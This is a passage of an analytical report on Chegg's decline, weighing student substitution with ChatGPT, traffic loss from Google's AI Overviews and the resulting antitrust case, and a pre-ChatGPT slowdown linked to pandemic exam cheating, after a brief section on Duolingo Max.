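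Max sold moderately well. In autumn 2025, 9% of subscribers, about a million people, had it, which *Story Stocks* (2025) describes as slightly below expectations. Max subscribers were slightly more likely to renew than Super subscribers, according to early figures in Barchart's *The 5 Most Interesting Analyst Questions From Duolingo’s Q3 Earnings Call*. In February 2026 von Ahn still called Max one of the most commercially successful consumer AI products from a company outside the leading AI developers.

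Duolingo has stopped trying to charge a separate, higher price for AI features. It is now moving individual Max subscribers to a Super family plan at the same price, so it won't lose their payments immediately, though some may choose a cheaper plan when they renew. Duolingo is keeping Video Call, which now costs so much less to run that the company can afford to offer it to about ten times as many learners. Its tests suggested that including Video Call in Super would be good for revenue.

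## The view that students replaced Chegg with free chatbots

The most common explanation for Chegg's collapse is that students stopped paying for answers once they could get them for free from ChatGPT. Small (2026) wrote in *This $14 Billion Business* that AI tools "offered instant answers for free, making Chegg obsolete".

Chegg charged up to $19.95 a month for written solutions to textbook questions and help from experts. A chatbot takes any problem, including one a professor has just written, answers within seconds and explains a step again if the student asks. In Kruppa's *How ChatGPT Brought Down an Online Education Giant* (2024), an article for the Wall Street Journal, Jonah Tang, a business student in San Diego, says that ChatGPT is free and answers at once, and that students needn't wonder whether it has their problem. This undercuts Chegg's main asset, its library of solved problems.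 A bigger library is valuable because it is more likely to contain the problem a student needs, but students don't need one if a chatbot can work out each answer on the spot.

Chegg's own executives made much the same argument. In Chegg's *CHGG Q1 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), Rosensweig said the students Chegg was losing would normally have paid, reluctantly, around midterms or finals, but now had "a new free site to go try". By July, according to Fortune (2025), he was calling himself a "poster child" for disruption by AI.

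The May 2023 warning is strong evidence for this view because Chegg's managers could see daily sign-ups, had good reason to play the problem down, and were not yet seeking damages from Google. But Rosensweig claimed only a small effect, which he described as "on the margin" and "not substantial yet", and he said Chegg was still bringing in millions of new customers a year.

### Why Chegg had felt safe

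Three months earlier, on the *CHGG Q4 2022 Earnings Call*, Rosensweig told an analyst that OpenAI did not plan to keep ChatGPT free: "They can't run it if it's free." He thought OpenAI would mainly sell its technology to companies like Chegg, which would build it into their own products. OpenAI did sell its models to other companies, but it also kept a free version of ChatGPT.

Chegg's other protection was accuracy. Early chatbots made many mistakes in mathematics and science, and some employees thought this made Chegg safe, according to Kruppa. But within months, staff found that some GPT-4 answers scored higher in internal evaluations than those of Chegg's human experts. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month that student interest in ChatGPT jumped, according to Rosensweig.

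This finding is striking but short on detail. Kruppa gives no scores or subjects, so GPT-4 could have beaten the experts on some questions while losing on most. GPT-4 was also available at first only in the paid version of ChatGPT. Free users had an older model, GPT-3.5, until May 2024, when OpenAI gave them limited access to GPT-4o, which was roughly as good as GPT-4 or better.

The older model was already good enough for simple programming homework. *Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI* (Chen, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier tests in which ChatGPT did well on introductory programming problems. The paper also reports signs of copying from ChatGPT in homework that the course's software marked correct in spring 2023. So Chegg had probably lost its accuracy advantage in introductory programming by then. In harder mathematics and science, free chatbots probably caught up later,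 with the better models of 2024.

A free answer can also replace a better paid one if the difference in quality isn't worth $19.95 a month to the student. In late 2024, Gizmodo's *Chegg Is On Its Last Legs* still compared chatbots, without citing any test, to a calculator that is right half the time, but it acknowledged that most students didn't seem to care.

### What students say they use

Surveys show that students took up chatbots quickly. The college-information sites BestColleges and Intelligent ran two early American polls, covered in Social Science Space (2023) and EdScoop's *A third of college students using ChatGPT on homework, survey finds*. Chegg ran international surveys in 2023 and 2025, reported in *Over Half (55%) of Undergraduate Students Worldwide Want Involvement of Human Expertise* (2023) and GovTech's *Survey*. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes,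 2025) is an independent study of one selective American college.

| Survey | Students asked | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BestColleges, March 2023 | 1,000 US college students | Had used ChatGPT or a similar tool | 43% |
| Intelligent, 2023 | 1,223 college students | Used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2022–23 | 30% |
| Chegg, 2023 | Undergraduates in 15 countries | Had used generative AI for their studies | 40% |
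| Chegg, 2025 | Nearly 12,000 undergraduates in 15 countries | Had used generative AI for their studies | 80% |
| Contractor and Reyes, 2025 | Students at one selective US college | Used AI for academic work | Over 80% |

The samples and questions differ, so small differences between the rows mean little. But Chegg's two surveys suggest that use roughly doubled in two years, and the independent study found a similar level of use.

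Students often use chatbots for the kind of help Chegg sells. Chegg reports that 56% of students in the 2025 survey who had used generative AI for their studies used it mainly to understand concepts or subjects. Contractor and Reyes also found that students used AI more for explanations and feedback than for producing finished work.

But much of the use has little to do with Chegg's main product. In Intelligent's poll, students used ChatGPT most for English, ahead of chemistry and biology. OpenAI reports that college-aged students mainly use AI to start papers and projects, summarise texts, explore topics and brainstorm. OpenAI's own software classified just over a quarter of the ChatGPT messages sent by users aged 18 to 24 as concerning education or learning. That category covers tutoring and teaching in general, so the figure doesn't show how many messages contain a homework problem that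 someone might have taken to Chegg.

The investment bank Needham came closer to measuring a shift from Chegg to ChatGPT by asking college students which products they intended to use. Between spring and autumn 2024, the share naming Chegg fell from 38% to 30%, while the share naming ChatGPT rose from 43% to 62%. Kruppa and Gizmodo both report these results, but neither gives the sample size.

Needham's figures are consistent with the view that students were switching, but they don't show how many did. ChatGPT gained 19 percentage points and Chegg lost 8, so even if everyone who gave up Chegg took up ChatGPT, most of ChatGPT's net gain came from other students. Some students also probably planned to use both, and students who say they will use a service may not intend to pay for it.

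### A programming course before and after ChatGPT

The best direct evidence that students switched comes from work they submitted. Chen and colleagues examined an introductory Python course for non-technical students at the University of Illinois. The same instructor taught it to 550 students in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT became popular, and to 433 in spring 2023, after it had.

The researchers looked for code that students on the course had little reason to write, such as:

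- programming techniques the course hadn't taught
- explanatory comments
- instructions to print a result when the question didn't ask for one
- extra lines that tested the program

Chen and colleagues collected answers to 23 homework questions from ChatGPT and from five websites, including Chegg and its competitor Course Hero, to learn where such code came from. The websites' answers contained more test code and printing, and ChatGPT's contained more comments. Between autumn 2022 and spring 2023, students' homework became more like ChatGPT's answers, with less test code and printing and more comments. They conclude that this is consistent with "an almost complete shift" from the websites to ChatGPT.

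One clue didn't fit, because untaught techniques became more common in students' homework even though they were about equally common in answers from ChatGPT and from the websites. The researchers also estimate that their method misses about 15% of copied answers, and that about 10% of homework answers with these features could be students' own.

The study is more informative than a survey of intentions because it doesn't rely on students to describe their own cheating. But it covers one course in a subject where chatbots were good early on. It also groups Chegg with four other websites and doesn't record who had a subscription, so it can't show how much money Chegg lost.

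Other studies support this view less clearly. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of American high schools, by Lee and others, that found no clear move towards cheating with ChatGPT in spring 2023, though younger students may have adopted it later. Zuzarte-Reis, Tajdini and Verano Merino found that programming students had moved from copying one another towards handing in work that looked like AI output. They did not measure AI use directly and make no claim about cause. If this shift did happen, some of ChatGPT's users used to get their answers free from classmates, so Chegg lost no business when those students switched.

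### CheggMate and what followed it

Chegg tried to counter ChatGPT by adding the same technology to its own product. Kruppa reports that employees asked for resources to automate answers with AI around 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and that Chegg's leaders initially refused. Rosensweig changed course in January 2023 after a two-and-a-half-hour meeting with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Northeastern University, he recalled telling his team that they were going to "rip our product down to its roots".

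The result was CheggMate, which Chegg announced in April 2023 as part of a GPT-4 partnership. It was supposed to combine GPT-4 with Chegg's solved problems and its network of 150,000 experts. Students would be able to ask questions in conversation, take practice tests and get help suited to how they learned. Chegg (2023) expected CheggMate to enlarge its market, and cited its own research showing that 85% of students would prefer study support that involved human experts.

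That preference was weak evidence of demand, because students can prefer human help without being willing to pay for it. Schultz said that in a later Chegg study, from August 2024, more than 75% of North American high school and college students had a medium or high willingness to pay for online tools that significantly improved their academic performance (MarketBeat's *Chegg Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024)). But students were asked about tools that worked, and a student who wanted to pay for one could have bought the better version of ChatGPT.

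Chegg dropped the CheggMate name within months, and Schultz later told Kruppa that CheggMate "was never a thing". In August 2023 Chegg announced a partnership with Scale AI, which helps other companies develop AI models. Constellation Research's *Why Chegg is using Scale AI to develop proprietary LLMs* (2023) describes a plan to build Chegg's own language models from its data and bring a new service to students over two semesters. Chegg planned to release 26 models for different subjects in stages, according to Insider Monkey's transcript of that month's call.

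Chegg later redesigned its home page around a text box much like ChatGPT's. In August 2024 it began guaranteeing that students would be satisfied with its content. That autumn it introduced an "AI arena", a system for testing new models and choosing the most accurate. It also planned features for practising and for comparing solutions, which would suit students who wanted to check an answer they already had from a chatbot.

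Some of this worked. Schultz said the guarantee was raising the share of new visitors who subscribed. In the third quarter of 2024, students asked 79% more questions than a year earlier even though Chegg had 13% fewer subscribers, so questions per subscriber roughly doubled.

AI didn't bring the others back, probably for several reasons. Chegg could improve its chatbot, but it couldn't match a price of zero. It also had little technology that others lacked, since its service runs partly on leading general-purpose models, according to its annual report for 2025. Fortune noted in 2023 that the study platforms Quizlet and Khan Academy were introducing AI tutors too. A student who had stopped visiting Chegg, whether because of ChatGPT or Google's search page, also wouldn't see that the product had improved.

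As Chegg became more like ChatGPT, students also had more reason to compare the two. Ahmed Assalmi, a student in Saudi Arabia, subscribed for help with a computer engineering problem and received an answer with a note that such responses could come from experts, Chegg's AI or OpenAI. "I felt scammed," he told Kruppa. He preferred ChatGPT's answer. Assalmi is only one customer, and Chegg said that 91% of its users were satisfied. But subscribers who pay for expert help and may be getting a chatbot's answer have good reason to try a free chatbot.

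### Did subscribers leave, or did new ones stop coming?

Popular accounts often say that Chegg's customers cancelled. Kruppa writes that students began to drop their subscriptions and ask chatbots their questions instead. The headline of Prakash (2023), *Chegg’s shares tumbled nearly 50%*, attributes to Chegg the similar claim that its customers were using ChatGPT "instead of paying for its study tools".

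But Chegg's May 2023 warning was about new sign-ups. Rosensweig called the problem "not at all a retention issue" and said a growing share of subscribers were choosing the $19.95 bundle. In the third quarter of 2024, monthly retention for Chegg's main study products was 0.3 percentage points higher than a year earlier. In the *CHGG Q4 2025 Earnings Call* in February 2026, Rosensweig said retention was at the highest levels he had seen.

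Chegg's remaining subscribers kept paying at least as reliably as before, even though most students had used generative AI by 2025 and Chegg's subscribers presumably had too. This is the best objection to the simple view that students replaced Chegg with free chatbots. If a chatbot fully replaced Chegg, many subscribers should have cancelled as soon as they discovered it. That they stayed suggests that some students use both or still find something at Chegg that they can't get from a chatbot.

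Defenders of the argument can reply that retention covers only the students who signed up. Suppose, as an invented example, that Chegg has 100 subscribers, 60 keen and 40 casual, and that each month 90% of the keen ones and 70% of the casual ones stay. Overall retention is 82%. If ChatGPT stops half of the casual students from joining, Chegg has 80 subscribers, of whom 68 stay, and retention rises to 85%. Retention can therefore improve because a company is losing its least committed customers. Rosensweig's description of the missing students as reluctant payers fits this pattern.

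Students can also switch without cancelling early. Rosensweig said in February 2023 that students were keeping Chegg for about five months, and that the company wanted to keep them over the summer and winter breaks. A student who uses Chegg in the spring, cancels for the summer as usual and uses ChatGPT in the autumn has replaced Chegg, but the loss appears only as a missing sign-up in September.

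The surveys above mostly measure whether students use AI. They show that a free alternative became popular among Chegg's potential customers, but not how many of them used it instead of Chegg. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the same students from term to term and ask those who had stopped paying for Chegg, or decided not to start, what they used instead and why.

In February 2026, Rosensweig made another argument against substitution, saying that Chegg continued to "convert well" when visitors did reach it and blaming Google for blocking the rest. He gave no conversion figures. Conversion could also have held up despite substitution if the remaining visitors were mostly students who had tried a chatbot and wanted something better, since they would be unusually likely to subscribe.

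## The view that Google's AI answers cut off Chegg's visitors

Chegg's managers attribute much of the collapse to Google. They argue that Google answers students' questions on its own results page, so many students never choose between Chegg and a chatbot. If they are right, Chegg's product may still appeal to the students who see it, but far fewer students do.

### How Chegg loses the visit

Google's software copies Chegg's pages into an index, which Google uses to produce search results. Chegg allows this because it wants to appear in those results. Godoy's *Google’s AI previews erode the internet, US edtech company says in lawsuit* reports Chegg's view of the bargain, in which Google earns advertising money from the results page and publishers get visitors when people click on the links.

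When a student types a chemistry problem into Google, AI Overviews uses a language model to write an answer, drawing on pages in Google's index, and shows it above the links. If the answer looks good enough, the student copies it without clicking on Chegg's link, and Chegg loses a possible subscriber.

Chegg also loses advertising views when fewer people visit, because it shows advertisements to visitors who never pay. In November 2025, it told investors that lower traffic had reduced both its subscribers and the visits on which it could sell advertising.

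Chegg's paywall probably makes it more vulnerable than most sites to Google's AI answers. People who click through to Chegg see the question they already had and a request for a monthly payment, not the full article they would get from a free encyclopedia. Even a mediocre free answer above the link is therefore a strong competitor.

Chegg can't easily avoid losing visitors by withdrawing its pages. A site that blocks Google's crawler also loses its search visitors. Search Engine Journal reports that publishers can now keep their content out of AI Overviews while staying in the search results, but they then lose any visits from the links inside those answers. Opting out might not remove the competing answer, because Google's model can use material from other sites and can often solve a standard homework problem without any particular page. Chegg loses the visit whether or not Google used its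 content, though that question matters a great deal to Chegg's legal complaint.

### What Chegg has disclosed about its traffic

Chegg first blamed AI Overviews in November 2024, when it reported its third-quarter results. In its results statement of 24 February 2025, it said that non-subscriber traffic had been 49% lower in January 2025 than a year earlier, compared with a decline of 8% in the second quarter of 2024.

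Non-subscriber traffic means visits by people without a paid account. This is the right group to watch because all new subscribers come from it. Chegg's students stay for about five months, so a loss on that scale would quickly reduce its number of subscribers.

Search engines have long supplied much of Chegg's audience, but the figure covers visitors from every source and doesn't isolate clicks from Google. It also compares a single month with a whole quarter. Chegg produced the figure itself and published it on the day it sued Google.

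Chegg's later statements were less specific. In October 2025 it attributed its largest round of layoffs to the "new realities of AI" and to Google sending less traffic to publishers. The following month it reported the damage to subscriptions and advertising but did not say what percentage of its traffic it had lost.

Chegg's advertising revenue, which depends on how many people visit the site, fell in 2025. Lower advertising rates could explain part of the fall, but it still supports Chegg's claim that it lost visitors and wasn't just converting fewer of them into subscribers.

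### How much AI Overviews reduce clicks

Independent researchers have found that people click less when Google shows an AI answer, though their estimates vary widely.

Chapekis and Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, studied the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share their data, for the Pew Research Center. In March 2025 the participants made nearly 69,000 Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

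This was real behaviour, which makes it better evidence than a survey, but it wasn't an experiment. Google tends to show summaries for questions, and people who ask a simple question may click less anyway, so some of the gap between 15% and 8% may have existed without AI.

Law and Guan (2025), in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 34.5%*, tried to deal with this by comparing changes over time. They work with Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. They took 300,000 informational search terms, half of which triggered AI Overviews. Click rates fell for both halves between March 2024 and March 2025, but for terms with an AI Overview, the top-ranked page's click rate ended up 34.5% lower than the trend in the other half would have predicted. Ahrefs repeated the analysis with December 2025 data and put the reduction at 58%.

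*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) has the strongest design. Google introduced AI Overviews in some countries and languages before others, so the study compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, which AI Overviews had not yet reached. An event that makes people curious about volcanoes should raise visits to the volcano article in every language, so a drop in English alone points to the AI answers. Across about 161,000 pairs of articles, AI Overviews reduced daily traffic to the English versions by roughly 15%.

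That is much smaller than the Ahrefs estimate, but the two measure different things. Law and Guan looked only at searches that showed an AI Overview. The Wikipedia study counted all visits to an article, including those from searches without an AI answer and those that didn't start on Google. The second kind of figure matters most to a website's owner because it covers the site's whole audience.

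In the Wikipedia study, the decline was substantially smaller for articles on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the subjects in which students most often need a worked solution. This seems to weaken Chegg's argument. But people read Wikipedia to learn about a topic, and a short summary may leave them wanting more, while a student who needs the answer to a homework question has no reason to keep reading once they have it.

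### Could the effect be large enough?

The Pew figures allow a rough test of whether AI Overviews could have halved Chegg's traffic. A drop in the click rate from 15% to 8% removes 47% of clicks, but only on searches where a summary appears. Chapekis and Lieb found summaries on about 60% of searches that began with a question word, and on 53% of searches of ten words or more. Homework problems are often long and often questions, so suppose that 60% of the searches that used to lead to Chegg now show a summary:

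loss of visits ≈ 60% × 47% ≈ 28%

This is a large loss, but well short of 49%. Even if every one of those searches showed a summary, the loss would be only 47%. Both figures are high estimates, because they assume that all of Chegg's visitors arrived through Google and that the summaries caused the whole difference in click rates.

So either AI Overviews hit Chegg much harder than the average site, or something else was also keeping students away. Chegg's paywall is a good reason to expect a larger effect than average, but students taking their questions straight to a chatbot could explain the extra loss equally well. The three studies show that AI Overviews substantially reduce visits to websites, but none looked at homework sites, so they don't show how much of Chegg's loss AI Overviews caused.

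### Google's account

Google denies that AI Overviews are depriving websites of visitors. When Chegg sued, Google's spokesperson Jose Castaneda told Godoy that people use Search more because of AI Overviews, that the overviews send traffic "to a greater diversity of sites", and that Google sends billions of clicks to websites every day.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said in *AI in Search* (2025) that total clicks from ordinary search results to websites had been relatively stable from year to year. She also said the average click had become more valuable, because fewer people returned to Google immediately after clicking. Google has also criticised the Pew study's method and called its sample of searches unrepresentative.

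Reid published no underlying figures, and Google has an obvious interest in the answer. Even if the claim is correct, Chegg could still have lost visitors, because total clicks can stay level while one kind of site loses half its visitors and another kind gains. Reid acknowledged that traffic was moving between sites, with forums, videos and podcasts among those gaining, and that people who want a quick answer may be satisfied without clicking. Students with a problem set due that night often want a quick answer.

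### Chegg's complaint

Chegg sued Google in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., on 24 February 2025. Godoy reports that the suit was believed to be the first by a single company accusing Google of breaking antitrust law through AI Overviews. Schultz, then Chegg's chief executive, said that Google was profiting from Chegg's content for free. Chegg also argued in the complaint that if publishers can't earn money from what they write, they will stop writing it, and the web will be left with little worth summarising.

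American law does not generally forbid a company from taking its suppliers' customers, so Chegg needed a theory of why Google's conduct was illegal. It relied on *reciprocal dealing*, in which a company will supply one thing only if the customer provides something else in return. For example, a town's only railway might refuse to carry a mine's coal unless the mine also gives it free coal for a power station that competes for the mine's customers. The mine would agree because it has no other way to move its coal.

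In Chegg's version, search traffic takes the place of rail transport. Publishers had long let Google copy their pages in order to appear in its results. Chegg alleged that they now also had to let Google use those pages for AI answers, which compete with the publishers' own sites. It argued that in a competitive market it could refuse and rely on other search engines, but that Google had excluded its rivals and left Chegg with "no meaningful alternative", in the words of Chegg's brief as quoted by MLex.

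Chegg had some reason to expect the court to take this argument seriously. Its case went to Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled in August 2024, in a case brought by the US Department of Justice, that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. But that ruling did not make everything Google did illegal, and Chegg still had to show that this particular conduct was anticompetitive.

Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, brought a similar suit on 12 September 2025. According to PPC Land (2025), the complaint sought treble damages (three times the loss), which US antitrust law allows a successful plaintiff to recover. Penske depends on readers and advertisers rather than students, but it gave much the same account of how Google took its visitors.

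### Google's defence in court

Google asked Mehta to dismiss the cases, arguing that the publishers' allegations, even if true, didn't describe a violation of antitrust law. It therefore did not need to prove that Chegg's traffic had not fallen.

Google's central argument was that there was no deal, since reciprocal dealing requires an agreement to exchange one thing for another. *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case* (Whitford, 2025) reports Google's position that neither Chegg nor Penske had alleged such an agreement. Google argued that it indexes pages their owners have put on the open web and never promised anyone visitors in return.

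Google also described its conduct as a lawful "refusal to deal" on Penske's preferred terms, according to Law360's *Penske Media Corporation et al v. Google LLC et al* (2025). American courts rarely force even a monopolist to do business on someone else's terms. Google therefore argued that it had no duty to index publishers' pages while leaving them out of its AI answers.

Finally, Google argued that AI Overviews were an improvement to Search and not a separate product. This matters because antitrust law can limit how companies use power over one product to push another, but mostly leaves them free to improve the products they already sell.

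Mehta seemed doubtful about some of this at a hearing in Penske's case. He reportedly said that the situation "all seems really unfair", that Google had built its improvement "on the backs of the publishers", and that product improvements do not escape antitrust scrutiny. Search Engine Journal concluded that Penske's case might survive. The remarks come from posts by Jason Kint, who attended the hearing and runs a trade association for publishers, so they may be a selective record. Mehta's comment about unfairness also does not necessarily mean that he thinks the arrangement is illegal.

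### The newspapers' case

By then Mehta had rejected related claims from two small newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle of Arkansas and Emmerich Newspapers of Mississippi. They had first sued in 2023, and he dismissed their case on 20 March 2026. Several parts of that decision, which PPC Land (2026) describes in detail, foreshadowed what happened to Chegg.

The newspapers argued that they were both suppliers of content to Google and buyers of its search traffic. Mehta found this contradictory, because the traffic would then be both what they bought and what they were paid. He also held that they weren't buying anything. Google charges nothing for a place in its ordinary results, and publishers put their pages online hoping people will click.

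The newspapers also failed to show that they had suffered a kind of harm they could sue over. Under antitrust law, a company usually can't sue over a monopoly in one market for injuries it suffers in another. The newspapers complained about Google's monopoly in search, but their lost profits and licensing fees arose in the market for online news. They also tried to show that Google had a monopoly in online news by citing a 66% market share, an inference Mehta called "utterly fanciful". That figure counted every visit to Google and YouTube, including visits by people looking for Amazon or watching old music videos.

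They also accused Google of *tying*, which means refusing to sell one product unless the buyer takes a second one. Mehta held that AI Overviews could not be the second product because they were "an integrated feature of Search". He reasoned that if an AI Overview were a separate product, every other kind of result on the page might be one too. He was more open to a claim about Gemini, Google's chatbot, which he thought might well be a separate product, but publishers don't buy Gemini either.

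In May, Chegg and Penske tried to distance themselves from this decision by asking for oral argument, saying that their claims differed from the newspapers' "in outcome-determinative ways" (summarised in MLex, 2026). They had some basis for this, since the newspapers had accused Google of tying, while Chegg's main theory was reciprocal dealing.

### The dismissal of Chegg's case

Despite the difference, Mehta dismissed both cases on 30 September 2026, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate", as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*.

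The reciprocal dealing claim failed because Chegg and Penske had alleged only an "expectation" that Google would send them visitors if they made their pages available for free. "But an expectation is not an agreement", Mehta wrote, as quoted in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026). He added that this arrangement was simply how a general search engine works.

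According to *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026), an article in the Japanese trade publication Media Innovation, the tying claim also failed, because the plaintiffs had not shown that there were two separate products. The claim that Google was attempting to monopolise a market failed because they had defined the market too vaguely. Mehta did not examine their claims under state law. The decision could be appealed, and neither Chegg nor Penske commented immediately.

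The ruling leaves open whether Google caused Chegg's losses. At this stage of a case, an American judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and asks only whether the conduct it describes would break the law, so Mehta did not need to decide whether AI Overviews reduced Chegg's traffic, and he heard no expert evidence about it. He wrote that the court was not "unsympathetic to the situation publishers now find themselves in" (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*), and suggested that the problem was one for Congress or regulators.

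PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) likewise notes that the dismissal leaves open the economic dispute over whether Google should pay for what it uses. Judge Mehta also did not decide whether Google's use of publishers' work infringes copyright. Google has reportedly begun testing payments to about 100 publishers for their contributions to its AI products.

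If the case had not been dismissed, each side could have demanded internal records from the other. Google's records could have shown how often it displayed AI answers on searches that used to lead to Chegg, and how many people still clicked. Chegg's could have shown how many visitors came from Google each month and how many of them subscribed. Those records would be much better evidence of why Chegg declined than anything either company has published.

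### Does Chegg's interest in the case discredit its explanation?

Chegg's claim for damages gave it a reason to blame Google rather than ChatGPT. Telling investors that Google was blocking customers was also easier for Chegg's managers than saying that customers had found something better, especially in 2025, when the company was looking for a buyer.

Chegg named AI Overviews as a cause of its decline three months before it sued Google, but this is weak evidence of sincerity, because it may already have been planning the case. Its filings are stronger evidence, because they continued to list students' use of chatbots as a cause, which hurt its claim and which Google's lawyers could have used against it.

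Chegg's statement that non-subscriber visits fell by 49% is reasonably good evidence that they fell by about that much, but poor evidence that Google was responsible for all of it. The fall in advertising revenue supports the figure, and a listed company that invents a number in its results risks action from regulators and shareholders. A company risks much less by overstating how much of a real decline is somebody else's fault.

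There is evidence beyond Chegg's own claims that Google was responsible for some of the decline. The Pew, Ahrefs and Wikipedia researchers had no stake in Chegg's lawsuit, and all found that AI answers reduce visits to other sites. Chegg relied heavily on search and sold short answers behind a paywall, so it is hard to believe that it escaped the effect.

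## The view that Chegg was in decline before the chatbots

Chegg stopped growing about a year before ChatGPT came out, so neither chatbots nor Google's AI answers can have started its troubles. AI may only have sped up a decline that had already begun. During the pandemic, Chegg gained many students who were studying at home and taking unsupervised exams. When they went back to campus, many of them no longer needed it.

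### The slowdown of late 2021

Chegg (2021) reported on 1 November 2021 that revenue for July to September was $171.9 million, 12% higher than a year earlier, and that subscribers had risen by 17% to 4.4 million. But Rosensweig told investors that a slowdown had become clear in late September. Chegg lowered its revenue forecast for 2021 to about $763 million and postponed its forecast for 2022. The share price fell by 48.8% the next day, according to the law firm Glancy Prongay & Murray's *Chegg, Inc*. The drop was about as steep as the one after the ChatGPT warning eighteen months later.

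Rosensweig blamed the pandemic. He said that new variants, better-paid jobs and fatigue had kept students from enrolling, and that those who did enrol were taking fewer and easier courses, with less graded work. He called the slowdown temporary and expected it to affect that school year.

Chegg beat its lowered forecast for 2021, but revenue slipped in 2022 even with Busuu's revenue included, and by the end of that year managers were worried about sign-ups. In November 2022 Schultz, then chief operating officer, emailed senior colleagues that they needed to go into 2023 focused on "reigniting our acquisition trends", meaning how fast Chegg gained customers. The email appears in *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), which the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection regulator, filed over Chegg's cancellation process. ChatGPT came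 out only at the end of that November, so it can't have caused the trends Schultz was worried about. The email is some of the best evidence for an earlier decline, because he was writing to colleagues rather than to investors or a court.

### Fewer students, or less work for them

American enrolment did fall in autumn 2021, by 2.7% or 476,100 students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Current Term Enrollment Estimates*. But enrolment had also fallen in autumn 2020, when Chegg was booming, and it was rising when Chegg's losses were worst. The table's enrolment figures for 2020 and 2021 come from NAICU's *Round-up* (2021), a digest by an association of private colleges. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from the National Student Clearinghouse's *Fall Postsecondary Enrollment Grows 4.5%, Rebounds Above Pre-Covid Levels* (2025) and the National Student Clearinghouse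 Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

| Year | Autumn enrolment, change on a year earlier | Chegg's revenue, change over the calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −3.4% (undergraduates) | +57% |
| 2021 | −3.2% (undergraduates, early data) | +20% |
| 2024 | +4.5% (all students) | −14% |
| 2025 | +1.0% (all students) | −39% |

If Chegg lost revenue in proportion to the fall in student numbers, a 2.7% drop in enrolment would have cost it about $21 million a year. That could turn slow growth into no growth, but it couldn't wipe out growth of 20% or more. By autumn 2025 there were 1% more students than in 2019, according to The Washington Times (2026). But community colleges were growing fastest and computing courses were shrinking, which may have hurt Chegg a little.

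Rosensweig's other point, about lighter courses and less graded work, is more plausible but harder to check. Enrolment figures would not show whether a college was setting the same number of students fewer problems. His prepared remarks gave no numbers for either change.

### Examinations at home

Researchers have better evidence on one source of the pandemic demand, which was students looking up answers during online exams.

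Lancaster and Cotarlan (2021), in *Contract cheating by STEM students through a file sharing website*, counted the questions that students posted on Chegg each day from September 2018 to August 2020 in computer science, physics, chemistry, and mechanical and electrical engineering. From September 2019 to March 2020, the daily average was 13% higher than in the same months a year earlier. From April to August 2020, after teaching had moved online, it was 196% higher than a year earlier, at about 20,000 questions a day. Many questions listed the marks available or seemed to contain numbers randomised for each student, which suggests that they came from exams.

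The researchers couldn't say what share of the questions came from exams, and students stuck at home also had honest reasons to ask for more help. More questions also don't necessarily mean more revenue, because a subscriber pays the same for one question a month as for twenty. Chegg's yearly subscriber count rose by 69% in 2020, while questions in these subjects nearly tripled from April to August, so existing subscribers were probably asking more questions.

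Instructors who traced individual students found that a substantial minority had used Chegg during exams. *Cheating and Chegg* (Broemer and Recktenwald, 2021) examined a second-year engineering course with more than 200 students. They took four exams in a supervised room before the campus closed in spring 2020 and six online afterwards. The instructor had written original questions under an unusual heading, so the researchers could find them on Chegg. Chegg told the researchers when accounts had opened those questions and from which internet addresses, and they matched the addresses with logins to the university's learning system.

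They found that 71 students had used Chegg during at least one exam. Seventeen had posted questions and 54 had only looked at posts. Only one post dated from before the campus closed, and its author wasn't enrolled in the class.

Broemer and Recktenwald found that 71 of the 82 students in their data had used Chegg to cheat. It doesn't follow that students use Chegg primarily for cheating, as the paper concludes, because the data covered only people who had opened one course's exam questions. It left out everyone who used Chegg only for ordinary homework.

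Smaller counts are consistent with this. Jenelle Conaway and Taylor Wiesen used Chegg's timestamps to study an accounting course. Nearly 13% of students used Chegg during final exams in spring 2020, and nearly a quarter did so that summer, according to George Mason University's *A new cheating technique has professors outmatched* (2023). In *How Students Cheat with Chegg Study*, Tom (2020) counted at least 14 such students among the 56 in an economics course. Instructors who catch many cheats are probably more likely to write about it, so these shares may be higher than typical. But the counts also miss students who found a similar question already in Chegg's library.

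The use of Chegg during exams was probably common enough to affect its revenue, since somebody had to pay for an account before a student could read an answer. But it's unclear how many people subscribed to use it in exams. Some of the demand outlasted the lockdowns. According to George Mason University, 46% of American college courses were online in 2022, compared with about a third before the pandemic.

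### The investors' lawsuit

Chegg's share price rose from about $31 at the start of November 2019 to $86 in August 2020, according to Lancaster and Cotarlan. After it dropped on 2 November 2021, the price was back at $32, and shareholders sued before the end of the year.

The shareholders alleged that Chegg had misled them about why it was growing. According to a summary by the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, they claimed that the growth was a temporary effect of remote education and came largely from cheating, which made it "an unstable business proposition". They made this argument a year before ChatGPT came out.

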